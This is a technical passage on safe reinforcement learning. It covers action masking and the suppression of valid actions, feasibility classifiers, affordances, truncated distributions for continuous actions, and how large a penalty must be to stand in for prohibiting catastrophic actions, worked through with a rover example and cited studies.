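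π(a) = exp(l_a) / Σ exp(l_j)

All four logits start at 1, so each action has probability 0.25. Suppose the agent picks a₀, receives a reward of 1, and the episode ends. The algorithm makes a₀ more likely by changing each logit in proportion to the reward times the derivative of log π(a₀) with respect to that logit. This derivative is 1 − π(a₀) for the logit of a₀ and −π(i) for the logit of every other action i.

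Now suppose a₂ is invalid. The mask replaces its logit with a huge negative number, such as −10⁸, before the softmax. The other three actions then have probability 1/3 each, and the gradient changes too:

| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ (invalid) | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient without mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
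| Gradient with mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The gradient with respect to the logit of a₂ is zero because the mask outputs the same constant whatever that logit is, so the update does not change the logit.

The masked update is legitimate even though the mask comes from outside the policy network. The policy gradient theorem, which guarantees that such updates follow the slope of the expected return, requires action probabilities that are differentiable in the network's parameters. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The network and the mask therefore form a differentiable policy, and the masked gradient is the true gradient of that policy. This argument assumes that the mask depends only on the state. A mask that changed with the network's parameters could switch abruptly, and the proof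 wouldn't cover it.

A programmer can easily make the mistake of sampling from the masked probabilities but computing the gradient from the unmasked ones, which Huang and Ontañón call naive masking. In the example, the agent then picks a₀, a₁ and a₃ with probability 1/3 each, and the average update is (0.083, 0.083, −0.25, 0.083). All three valid actions give a reward of 1, so none is better than the others, and the correct masked update averages zero. The naive update keeps lowering the logit of a₂, and would keep raising it if every reward were −1.

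The proof also doesn't cover how the network behaves without its mask. Suppose that after training, the best action's logit is 5 higher than that of each masked action. Without the mask, the best action is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as any one of them. Its probability is over 99 per cent if there is only one masked action, but about a fifth if there are 574.

### The strategy-game experiment of 2020

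Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources, with a reward of 1 for picking up each load and 1 for delivering it. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. They compared masking, naive masking, and penalties of 0, −0.01, −0.1 and −1 for each invalid action, and they also tested the masked agents with the mask removed. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, and each result averages four training runs with different random seeds. The mask covered only two of an action's eight components, the unit to command and the unit to attack, so even the masked agents could issue some invalid orders.

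| Map | Best penalty setting | Masking | Naive masking | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 17.4 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map, and even there the result depended on their size. A penalty of −0.01 gave a return of 40, while −1 gave 0. On the 24×24 map, agents without a penalty still selected an invalid square on about 198 of the 200 steps at the end of training. Penalties of −0.01 and −0.1 almost eliminated these selections, but the agents had learned to avoid the penalty without learning the task, and they still harvested almost nothing.

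When the mask was removed after training, the agent selected an invalid square about 150 times per game on the largest map, but still scored far more than any agent trained with penalties. Naive masking did surprisingly well, and on the smallest map its agents even learned to cross to the other side and harvest the resources there. But its policy changed much more sharply between updates, and on the largest map it took 49 per cent of the training time to reach a return of 40, compared with 18 per cent for correct masking.

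These results helped establish masking as standard practice, but they come from one simple task and a small training budget. They also don't separate the effect of wasted steps from the effect of the updates.

### How updates suppress valid actions elsewhere

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, argue that the updates themselves do much of the damage. On average, a policy gradient update changes the logit of action a in state s in proportion to

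π(a | s) × A(s, a)

where A(s, a) is the advantage, the Q-value of a minus the average Q-value under the current policy. In the four-action example, suppose the valid actions pay 1 and a₂ pays 0. The average is 0.75, so a₂ has an advantage of −0.75 and an average update of −0.19. If a₂ instead incurs a penalty of −1, its advantage is −1.5 and its update is −0.38. The penalty doubles the downward push.

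That is the right response in a state where a₂ is invalid. But an agent may have to walk along a corridor to a staircase and then use "descend", which is invalid everywhere else. In the corridor, updates make "right" more likely and "descend" less likely. The network uses the same parameters at the staircase, so "descend" also becomes less likely there before the agent has ever arrived. When the agent reaches the staircase, it almost never tries "descend".

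Zabounidis and colleagues prove a bound on this effect for a policy whose logits are linear in a fixed list of features φ(s), with a separate weight vector for each action. Let s* be an unvisited state where a is valid, and let all n actions start with equal probability. The theorem has two conditions:

- In every visited state, a is invalid and its Q-value is lower than that of the best valid action.
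- The features of s* overlap with those of the visited states. Formally, φ(s*) has a positive inner product with the average of φ(s) over visited states, where each state has weight π(a | s) × |A(s, a)|.

Each update then lowers the logit of a at s* by some amount κ, which is the learning rate times that inner product. If K is the total of these reductions after T updates, then

π(a | s*) ≤ exp(−K) / n

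In the proof, the logit of a has fallen by K, which multiplies its numerator in the softmax by exp(−K). Because the changes to all the logits at s* sum to zero and the exponential function is convex, the denominator can't fall below its starting value.

The paper describes the suppression as exponential in the number of training steps, but the bound is exponential in K, which can grow much more slowly. Each reduction κ is proportional to the probability of a in the visited states, and that probability also shrinks during training. If s* has exactly the same features as the visited states, K grows at most like the logarithm of T under the plain gradient updates that the theorem assumes, and the bound falls roughly as 1/T, which is still a serious handicap after millions of updates.

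Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the probabilities spread out. With a bonus of weight β and rewards of at most r_max, the theorem guarantees that the probability eventually stays above exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ))). For r_max = 1 and the 2020 experiment's settings of β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The actual probability may be much higher, but the guarantee has no practical value at such settings. A larger bonus would raise the bound but also make the agent act more randomly everywhere.

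The predicted fall in probability occurred in experiments. Craftax, a survival game, has 43 actions, of which five to eight are typically valid at any moment. "Descend" works only on a ladder, after the player has killed eight monsters on the current floor. Without masking, its average probability in states where it was valid fell from 1/43 (0.023) to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With masking, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1. In a corridor task from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon environments, the probability of "open door" fell from 0.09 to below 0.001.

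The agents eventually recovered. After a billion frames in Craftax, the largest network scored 43.9 without masks and 45.6 with them, a far smaller gap than in the 2020 experiment. In a simpler version of the game, the same network did slightly better without masks (19.2 against 18.9). Suppression seems mainly to delay learning, and how much it lowers the final score depends on how much training remains after the agent first reaches the states it needs.

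### Training with a mask and running without one

A simulator can supply exact masks during training, but a robot in the field may have nothing to supply them. The masked agents in Craftax failed completely without their masks. Their return was −0.9, which an agent can get by losing nine points of health and achieving nothing.

Zabounidis and colleagues trace the failure to the network's internal features. A masked agent never needs to recognise when an action is valid, because the mask supplies that information. In masked agents, the features in states where an action was valid had a correlation of about 0.8 or higher with those in states where it wasn't. Their remedy, feasibility classification, adds an output for each action that predicts whether the action is valid. The network learns to make these predictions alongside the main task, with the true masks as labels. The correlation fell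 to about 0.4, and the predictions could then replace the true masks.

Not all prediction errors matter equally. If the classifier wrongly rejects an action that the policy would have ignored anyway, nothing changes, but a wrongly rejected "descend" can end progress. The best version therefore gives more weight to errors that would change the policy more. These are the Craftax returns for the largest network:

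| Training | With true masks | Without true masks |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and standard classifier | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask and policy-weighted classifier | 48.8 | 43.2 |

Switching from true masks to predicted ones lowers the score of the agent with the policy-weighted classifier from 48.8 to 43.2, a drop of about 11 per cent. The paper reports a drop of 2 per cent, but it compares 43.2 with 43.9, the score of a different agent that trained without masks. The classifier is about 99 per cent accurate, but it judges 43 actions at each step, so it still makes an error every two or three steps on average.

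For this network, a designer who knows that no masks will be available later gets about the same final score by never using them. The smallest of the three networks did slightly better with predicted masks (28.6 against 26.9). The classifier also lets an engineer inspect and correct its predictions.

The paper counts an action as valid only if it is both possible and safe, so walking into lava is invalid. But the theorem's first condition doesn't hold for every unsafe action. For example, the rover's "descend" has the highest Q-value on Ridge, so a learner without masking would raise its probability there.

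### Learning which actions are available

Feasibility classification still needs someone to write down the true rules for the training environment. In *What can I do here?*, Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) define availability by what an action achieves. They take the term "affordance" from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for the actions that an environment makes possible for a particular creature. Water, for example, affords swimming to a fish.

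One definition of affordances gives each action an intent, which is the desired probabilities of the next states from each starting state. A state affords the action if the actual probabilities are within a distance ε of the intended ones, where the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the intent of "left" is to move one cell to the left, and the move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in place. The distance is then 0.2, so the state affords "left" if ε is at least 0.2. Next to a wall on the left, the distance is 1, so the state does not afford "left" if ε is below 1. Whether a state affords an action does not depend on whether the action is a good idea, so a coffee machine affords making coffee even to an agent that is about to go to sleep.

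A planner can treat the intended outcomes as its model and ignore every action that a state doesn't afford. If the absolute differences between intended and actual probabilities sum to at most ε for every state and action, the resulting policy loses at most

2εγR_max / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest reward. This is a loose guarantee. With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 9, while the highest possible value of any state is 10.

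In experiments on gridworlds of up to 25×25 cells, planning with affordances was much faster than planning without them, especially on grids larger than 15×15. When the planner also had to estimate the transition probabilities from data, the best size for the affordance set depended on how much data it had. With 25 to 200 short random walks on a 19×19 grid, medium-sized sets gave the smallest loss. Very small sets left out useful actions, while large ones included many actions whose effects the planner had estimated badly. With more data, larger sets did better.

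Khetarpal and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict affordances in a box with a wall across it. They used its predictions to filter the training data for a second network that modelled movement, and tested a displacement larger than any in that data. For a move away from the wall, all five filtered models made reasonable predictions, but only one of five ordinary models did. For a move into the wall, an ordinary model predicted that the agent would pass through it, but the affordance network ruled the move out. The designer still had to supply the intents and a test of whether each had succeeded.

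Action elimination learns directly which actions to drop. Zahavy and colleagues (2018) applied it to text games with more than a thousand possible commands. The game sent a signal when a command was invalid, a second network learned to predict that signal, and the Q-learning agent chose from the remaining commands. If the network keeps an invalid command, the agent may waste a step trying it, but the game's signal then helps correct the network. But if the network drops a valid command, the agent stops trying it and may never collect the data that would reveal the mistake. Elimination methods therefore usually drop an action only when a confidence bound supports doing so.

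A learner can also build the action set from estimated values, without any signal about validity. It keeps a range for each Q-value and drops an action when the top of that action's range is below the bottom of another's. On Ridge, the true Q-values are 29 for "survey", 24.3 for "return" and 30 for "descend". If each range extends 1 above and below the true value, the learner drops only "return". Once the ranges narrow to 0.4 on each side, it drops "survey" too, leaving only "descend", which leads to the crater. These sets speed up the search for high-value actions, but they don't protect against failures that the rewards leave out.

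Conformal prediction, a general statistical method, can set the width of such ranges. It uses held-out examples with known answers to choose a margin so that the range contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. This guarantee holds on average over new cases drawn in the same way as the examples, but not necessarily for every individual state. It weakens further while an agent is learning, because each change in the agent's policy changes the states it visits.

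### Continuous action sets

The masks described so far need a list of actions. A continuous action, such as a drone's thrust, can take any value in a range, so the feasible actions form a region. Policies for such actions usually sample from a normal distribution, which can produce values outside that region. One remedy is to replace each infeasible action with the nearest feasible one. But many sampled actions then map to the same feasible action, so a small change in the policy may not change the action taken, and the gradient can vanish.

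Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, instead cut off the part of the distribution outside the feasible region and rescale the rest. If Z is the probability that the original distribution assigned to the region, the new log-probability of a feasible action is

log π(a | s) − log Z

Z depends on the policy's parameters, so it affects the gradient. Earlier work sampled from the truncated distribution but left out log Z, which is the continuous version of naive masking. Suppose the policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the feasible actions lie between 1 and 2, and they all earn a return of 1, so there is again nothing to learn. The correct update to the mean is proportional to a − 1.38, which averages zero over actions sampled from the truncated policy. Without log Z, the update is proportional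 to a, so every sample pushes the mean upwards.

Z has an exact formula if the region is a box and the policy chooses each coordinate independently. For a polytope, a region with flat sides, Stolz and colleagues estimate Z from a box that fits inside the region, the smallest box that surrounds it, or a mixture of the two. Their method chooses an action by drawing from the original distribution up to 100 times and keeping the first feasible result. If all draws fail, it switches to a random walk within the region, which is slower but has a predictable running time.

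Stolz and colleagues tested the method on reaching a goal among obstacles in two and three dimensions, and on stabilising a simulated quadrotor, with ten training runs per algorithm. The feasible regions came from a safety analysis of a known model. Agents that left out log Z mostly failed to learn, except for PPO on the quadrotor with polytopes, which did slightly better without log Z than with the approximations. In the obstacle tasks, the surrounding box gave the best returns for polytopes, even though it was the least accurate estimate in most of a separate numerical test. The researchers suspect that the more accurate estimates become unstable when the feasible region is very small.

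### Action sets too large to list

Some action sets are finite but far too large to mask one action at a time. Suppose a hospital has five classes of patient, with ten people waiting in each, and five wards with ample room. For each class, there are 3,003 ways to send up to ten patients to the wards, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁷ combined decisions.

Splitting an action into components helps when the components are nearly independent. Huang and Ontañón's game has more than 3 billion possible actions on the 24×24 map, but their network needs only 1,188 outputs because it has separate outputs for each of the eight components. This works less well for the wards, because a shared limit on beds links all the choices. Whether one class's patients will fit depends on where the others are sent, so a mask for that class has to take the other choices into account.

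Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman–Taylor Score Decoding for Markov Decision Processes with State-Dependent Feasible Action Sets*, leave the constraints to an optimisation program. The network outputs a short list of scores z, and the program, or decoder, selects the feasible action that maximises

r(s, a) + z · φ(a)

Here φ(a) describes the system after the action but before any random events. For the wards, it lists how many patients are still waiting and how many are in each ward. The exact Q-value has the same first term, but its second term is the discounted expected value of what follows φ(a). The decoder approximates that value with a linear function whose slopes are the scores.

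In the ward example, this gives a net score to each pairing of a patient class and a ward. Suppose three patients of one class are waiting, ward A has two free beds and a score of 2, and ward B has three free beds and a score of −1. The decoder sends two patients to A and keeps the third waiting. If B's score rises to 0.5, the decoder sends the third patient to B. It considers only feasible actions, so it never assigns a ward more patients than it has free beds. The learning algorithm treats the decoder as part of the environment and needs no gradient through it, so standard PPO works unchanged.

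This approach requires solving an optimisation problem at every step, and it restricts the choice of policies because some good policies may not correspond to any set of scores. Chen and colleagues prove that the total loss is at most the learning algorithm's error plus a term for the values that a linear score can't represent. The decoder still picks the best action if the part that the score can't represent varies less between feasible actions than the gap between the best action and the next best. The designer also has to know the rewards, the constraints and the immediate effect of each action, which is common in operations research but rare in robotics.

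In a queueing problem with two customer classes and two groups of servers, small enough to solve exactly, the method's costs were between 1.1 and 2.5 per cent above the optimum. In an inventory problem, shops could send stock to each other, and some was lost when too much arrived at once. The linear approximation worked poorly when these losses were heavy. Costs were then 11.4 per cent above the optimum, compared with 1 per cent when there were no losses, and the decoder chose the optimal action only about half the time. Adding squares and products to φ(a) cut the excess cost to 0.6 per cent, but it also added more scores to learn and made the optimisation problem harder.

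## Whether a large penalty can replace a prohibition

A designer may not need to remove a catastrophic action if its value is low enough that the agent won't choose it. In the rover example, the designer could leave "descend" available and give a penalty p for entering Crater. Setting this penalty is harder than setting one for an invalid action, such as driving into a wall, because p must outweigh all the reward the agent can collect on the way to Crater.

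### The size of the penalty in the rover example

On Ridge, descending earns 30 immediately and costs p one step later, when the rover slides into Crater. Its Q-value is therefore 30 − 0.9p. Surveying forever is worth 20, so the penalty deters the rover if

30 − 0.9p < 20

which means that p must exceed 10/0.9, or about 11.1. Above that threshold, the rover behaves exactly as if the designer had deleted "descend", and the optimal values are again 20 at Ridge and 18 at Base. Raising p further changes neither value, because the rover never pays the penalty.

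The threshold depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designer multiplies every reward by 100, p must exceed 1,111. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports a similar effect in an experiment where an agent explores a grid with holes: when the cost of a hole was lower, the penalty coefficient had to be larger to get similar results. The threshold also depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.95 the rover needs no penalty, since surveying is already worth 40, but at γ = 0.5 surveying is worth only 4 and p must exceed 52.

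Delay can matter even more. Suppose Slope is long enough that the penalty arrives n steps after the rover chooses to descend. Discounting reduces the penalty to 0.9ⁿp, so the threshold becomes 10/0.9ⁿ, which is about 82 for n = 20 and 1,940 for n = 50. A penalty of 15 deters the rover on the original slope but not on one with a five-step delay, although both descents end in the same crater.

The designer could avoid this problem by applying the penalty when the agent enters Slope. A penalty just above 10 would then be enough, however long the slide takes. But the designer would first have to know that Slope is a dead end, which requires computing the viability kernel.

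### A general bound for deterministic problems

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a penalty C that is large enough to replace a prohibition in any deterministic problem where failure follows soon after an unsafe action. They treat failure states as absorbing and apply the penalty at every step the agent spends there. The designer has to list the failure states but doesn't have to identify the dead ends.

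The derivation compares the best possible outcome of an unsafe action with the worst possible outcome of a safe one. Suppose every reward lies between r_min and r_max, and an unsafe action leads to a failure state within H steps. At best, the agent earns r_max on each of those H steps and then pays C forever, which is worth

[ r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ ] / (1 − γ)

A safe action leaves the agent able to avoid failure forever, so it is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ). The unsafe action is always worse if the first quantity is below the second, which gives

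C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

For the rover, r_max is 30, r_min is 0 and H is 2, because the rover descends and slides before its first step in Crater. The bound is 30/0.81 − 30, or about 7.0 per step. This is higher than the exact threshold of about 1.2 because the bound allows for a slide that also gives a reward of 30 and for safe actions that give no reward.

For the bound to be correct, H must count the steps to failure from the unsafe action itself. Thomas and colleagues define H as the number of steps to failure from a dead end, which is 1 for Slope. But their proof uses the same number for an action that leads into the dead end, so it leaves out a step. With H = 1, the formula gives a threshold of 3.3, which happens to be enough for the rover but isn't enough in general. If sliding also gave a reward of 30 and every safe action gave 0, descending would still be worth about 29 at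 C = 3.4.

The agent must also predict the failure before it happens. Thomas and colleagues prove a second result for an agent whose learned model predicts a set of possible next states for each action, assuming the set always contains the true one. The agent values each action by the worst state in that action's set. If at least one action has a value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the agent's choice is safe.

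Their practical algorithm learns several neural-network models and uses them to simulate ten steps ahead from states it has visited. It recalculates C from the rewards seen so far. The proof doesn't cover this algorithm because it averages over the models instead of taking the worst case, which the researchers found too cautious. They tested it on four simulated walking or running robots, where failure meant falling over or, in one task, touching the ground with the head. Its returns were similar to or better than those of four safe-learning methods that don't learn a model, and it still had some failures, but only a fraction as many. Larger values of C led to fewer failures but slower learning.

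### When penalised and constrained optima coincide

Deterring unsafe actions is only half of what a designer wants, because the agent should also choose the best of the safe policies. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, give conditions under which a finite penalty achieves both:

- Transitions involve no chance.
- Rewards are bounded.
- The failure set is absorbing, so the agent collects nothing after it fails.
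- From every state outside the viability kernel, failure comes within T steps whatever the agent does.

Under these conditions, there is a threshold p* such that every optimal policy under a penalty above p* is safe from every state in the kernel and optimal among safe policies. The third condition is mainly a convenience, because a larger penalty can offset the limited reward that an agent might collect after failing. The fourth is essential to the proof, because discounting could make any fixed penalty negligible if an agent could postpone failure for as long as it liked. A finite deterministic model always meets the fourth condition, because an agent that can postpone failure for more steps than there are states must revisit a state, and can then repeat that loop forever without failing.

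In discrete time, their formula for the threshold is

p* = [ R₁(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R₂ − R₃)/γ − V_min ] / γᵀ

R₁ is the highest reward available outside the kernel, and R₂ is the highest reward of any action that leaves the kernel or starts outside it. R₃ is the lowest reward of an action that stays inside, and V_min is the lowest value of any state in the kernel when the agent must stay safe. For the rover, R₁ = 0, R₂ = 30, R₃ = 0, V_min = 18 and T = 1, so p* is about 17.0. Massiani and colleagues apply the penalty one step later than in the calculation above, which raises the exact threshold from 11.1 to 12.3. Because p* is above that threshold, their formula is sufficient but not tight.

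The division by γᵀ makes the threshold grow exponentially with the time to failure, as on the rover's long slope. A more patient agent discounts the penalty less, but more patience doesn't always lower the threshold. In one of their examples, a robot on a shelf receives a reward of −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and +1 per unit of time while falling off. A very short-sighted robot needs a large penalty because it discounts the impact heavily. A very patient one needs a larger penalty than a moderately patient one because it gives more weight to the negative rewards along the shelf.

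The penalty needed also depends on the reward. Massiani and colleagues computed penalty thresholds for a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. When the only reward was 1 for being at the target position at zero speed, any positive penalty was enough. Two other rewards, meant only to make the task easier to learn, raised the threshold. A reward of 1 for being near the target position at any speed required a penalty of about 111, because the satellite could collect this reward while already heading for failure. A reward that was instead reduced for high speed and thrust required a penalty of about 136.

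These results assume an agent that always takes the action with the highest value. Many algorithms instead add an entropy bonus. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) shows that with this bonus, no finite penalty reproduces the constrained solution exactly, because every action keeps some probability. If the bonus has a weight of 1, for example, the agent chooses an action valued 10 below the best about once for every 22,000 times it chooses the best one. A larger penalty can make the probability of a prohibited action as small as the designer likes, and above a finite threshold, the policy's most probable action matches that of the constrained solution.

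The bonus can also make behaviour safer. An agent rewarded for having many options tends to avoid places where most actions are unsafe. In a gridworld with a cliff, increasing the weight on the bonus moved the agent's preferred route away from the edge and made it longer. Policies of this kind also performed better in tests when random disturbances changed their actions, although the evidence for this comes from experiments, not a proof.

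### Uncertain outcomes

Chance makes the required penalty depend on the probability of failure. Suppose "descend" always pays 30 but reaches Slope only with probability q, and otherwise leaves the rover on Ridge. If the rover descends once and then surveys forever, it expects

30 − 0.9qp + 0.9(1 − q) × 20

This is below 20 only if

p > (28 − 18q)/(0.9q)

| Probability of reaching Slope, q | Penalty needed | Average number of descents before reaching Slope |
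|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 291 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 3,091 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 31,091 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | about 311,000 | 10,000 |

For each q above zero, some finite penalty is large enough to stop the rover from descending, but no single finite penalty is large enough for every such q. A designer who believes that q is 0.01 might choose a penalty of 4,000, but the rover will still descend if q is really 0.001. To delete the action instead, the designer needs to know only that q is above zero.

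If p is below the threshold, the rover descends on every step until it reaches Slope, because it is in the same state with the same options each time. It eventually reaches Slope with probability 1. At q = 0.0001 the crash comes after 10,000 steps on average, and discounting gives a penalty that far in the future almost no weight in the rover's calculation.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their bound to random transitions, but it has the same difficulty. They call an action irrecoverable if the probability of eventual failure is at least u whatever the agent does next, and they assume that such an action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least v. Their formula for C divides by vγᴴ − u. They also note that v can't exceed u, so the divisor is negative. Dividing by it reverses the inequality, and if r_max is positive, no positive penalty satisfies the corrected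 condition, so the formula doesn't supply a safe penalty.

Whether the rover's behaviour is a mistake depends on what p represents. If losing the rover is as bad as losing 5,000 units of reward, then at q = 0.0001 each descent earns 30 and carries an expected penalty of 0.45. The rover is right to descend, and a prohibition would make it forgo most of the reward it could earn. If the designer means that the rover must never enter Crater, p is instead a setting that the designer has to recalculate whenever the rewards, the discount factor or the terrain changes.

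A very large penalty can also deter actions that the designer wanted to keep. Suppose p is 320,000, enough to deter "descend" at q = 0.0001, and surveying also carries some chance of slipping onto Slope. Once that chance exceeds about four in a million per step, the rover stops surveying and returns to Base. Prohibiting every action that could fail would be stricter still, because it would remove "survey" however small the chance of slipping was. Since most actions in the physical world carry some risk, a designer who rejects penalties still has to decide how much risk to accept.

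### The Minmax penalty

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for a penalty that works for every task in a given environment. They consider undiscounted problems in which each run ends in either a safe or an unsafe final state. They call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of an unsafe ending, so the definition still applies when the agent can't rule out failure.

The formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest expected time to reach a final state, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. The controllability C measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. For each pair of policies, the probability of a safe ending differs most from some starting state, and C is the smallest of these maximum differences over all pairs. Read literally, this makes C zero whenever two different policies are equally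 safe from every starting state, so the definition makes sense only if it is limited to pairs that differ in safety.

Written as a positive number, the Minmax penalty is the larger of −r_min and

(r_max − r_min) × D/C

The numerator covers the most an agent could gain during a run by choosing a less safe policy. Dividing by C allows for the possibility that this policy is only slightly more likely to end badly, in which case the agent expects to incur only a small part of the penalty. If two policies differ by 0.01 in their probability of a safe ending, the penalty must be 100 times as large as it would need to be for the same gain if they differed by 1. A small q has the same effect in the rover example.

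The paper illustrates this with a chain of four states. The agent can reach the goal in two steps or an unsafe state in one, and each step gives a reward of −1. If actions always have their intended effect, the agent enters the unsafe state when the penalty there is only 1, because this saves a step, and it chooses the goal once the penalty exceeds 2. If actions sometimes have the opposite effect, controllability falls. At an error probability of 0.4, it is 0.2, which multiplies D by five in the formula.

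Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any penalty above the Minmax value makes every optimal policy safe, whatever the task. This is a worst-case guarantee, and many tasks need a much smaller penalty. Their claim that any penalty below the Minmax value makes every optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task, is therefore too strong. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and an agent can move in one step to a safe goal worth 1 or to an unsafe state. The Minmax penalty is 2, but a penalty of 0.5 already keeps the agent out of the unsafe state.

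Calculating D and C exactly would require checking every policy, so the practical algorithm estimates the penalty during learning. It records the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with the lowest value minus the highest, which amounts to setting C to 1. Accidents lower the agent's value estimates, which can increase the penalty.

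The first test of the learned penalty used a small grid containing lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Small fixed penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. As the actions became less reliable, the algorithm learned larger penalties, but failures still rose because the agent started next to the lava.

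In a harder task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and any collision ended the run. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate compared with an ordinary learning algorithm and two algorithms that used an explicit cost limit of zero. Returns were lower, partly because the rewards encouraged moving straight towards the goal. The ordinary algorithm was penalised only 1 for each collision, so some of the improvement may have come just from using a larger penalty. The method covers only failures that end the run, and treats them all as equally bad.

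### Dead ends in goal-directed planning

Planning problems with a goal usually use costs instead of rewards, and the agent tries to reach the goal at the lowest expected cost. A dead end is a state from which the goal is unreachable. The standard theory of stochastic shortest paths assumes that there are none. Without that assumption, a policy that might enter a dead end can have an infinite expected cost, and if every policy might enter one, expected cost can't be used to choose between them.

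In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) propose separate models for finite and infinite losses. Their example of a finite loss involves a traveller with an expensive concert ticket. A private jet would almost certainly arrive on time, but a cheap flight with a risky connection may be the better choice, since missing the concert costs only the ticket price. For infinite losses, they consider people climbing Mount Everest, who may assign an infinite penalty to their own deaths.

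The finite model assigns a penalty D to a dead end. In its simplest version, a state from which the goal can still be reached may have a higher expected cost than a dead end. Suppose D is 100, and the only action in some state costs 1.01 and leads to the goal with probability 0.01 and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost of that state is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, compared with 100 for a dead end.

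Kolobov and colleagues say that increasing D can't remove this paradox, but this is true only if the cost of the action grows with D, as they assume. If the action still costs 1.01 and D rises to 200, the expected cost is 199.01, and the order is correct again. Their broader point still holds, since for any fixed D the paradox occurs in some problems.

Their solution is to let the agent give up in any state for a cost of D. No state can then cost more than D, and the Bellman equation becomes

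J(s) = min { D, min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ] }

where J(s) is the lowest expected cost from s and c is the cost of an action. This is an ordinary shortest-path problem with one extra action in every state, so standard algorithms can solve it. The extra action is realistic for the traveller, who can stay at home. It is less realistic for an aircraft in a storm, because a pilot can't end the flight by accepting a known loss.

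The infinite model ranks policies by their probability of reaching the goal, and uses cost only to break ties. The planner first computes P(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state, and keeps only the actions that achieve it. It then finds the cheapest policy among the remaining actions, counting only the runs that succeed. To do this, it removes the dead ends and replaces each transition probability with

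p(s′ | s, a) × P(s′)/P(s)

which is the probability of that transition given that the agent eventually reaches the goal. The first stage therefore produces a state-dependent action set, and no saving in the second stage can bring back an action that the first stage removed.

Kolobov and colleagues prove that each problem has a finite penalty above which the two models have the same optimal policies. In their example, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while another costs 1 and leads to a dead end half the time. If a dead end carries a penalty of D, the expected costs are 3 and 1 + 0.5D. These are equal at D = 4, where a planner may choose either action, so D must exceed 4 to rule out the risky one. If the risky action failed only one time in 100, D would have to exceed 200.

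They also compared the two models on 21 benchmark problems, most of which had unavoidable dead ends. They chose a penalty of D = 500 by inspecting the problems, and the resulting policies were optimal under both models. The finite-penalty model was at least ten times faster to solve. This is a strong practical argument for penalties, but they knew of no principled way to choose D, and they had to solve the slower model too to confirm that 500 was enough.

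### Learning from penalties

The thresholds so far describe optimal policies. A learner without a model has to discover the penalty by incurring it, which is difficult when failures are rare. If the rover's q is 0.0001, there is a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 trial descents will include no slide, and "descend" will appear to earn 30 with no risk. Even after some crashes, the learner needs much more data to estimate the average penalty per descent accurately. With a penalty of 311,000, estimating that average to within about 1 takes roughly 10 million descents, including about 1,000 crashes.

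A learner trained with penalties can also forget which actions are catastrophic. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes an agent that learned the video game Pong while a human blocked every catastrophic action. When penalties replaced the blocking, the agent still occasionally took catastrophic actions. In an ordinary agent that had mastered the game, the probability of a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. An agent that avoids a mistake stops collecting examples of it, so its estimate of the danger can become inaccurate.

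*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) found the same pattern in deep Q-networks, which periodically repeated mistakes however bad the consequences. Its remedy is a separate network that learns to recognise when a catastrophe is near and adds a penalty before it happens. This reduced the problem in the experiments, but the network still needs examples of catastrophes.

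Penalties are popular partly because they work with any reinforcement learning algorithm and need no separate safety component. But the agent then has to learn safety and the task from the same signal. *FAITH* (2026) notes that when the two conflict, an update that improves safety can undo progress on the task. *CSPO* (2026) notes that large penalties also make gradient estimates noisier and can make the agent too cautious.

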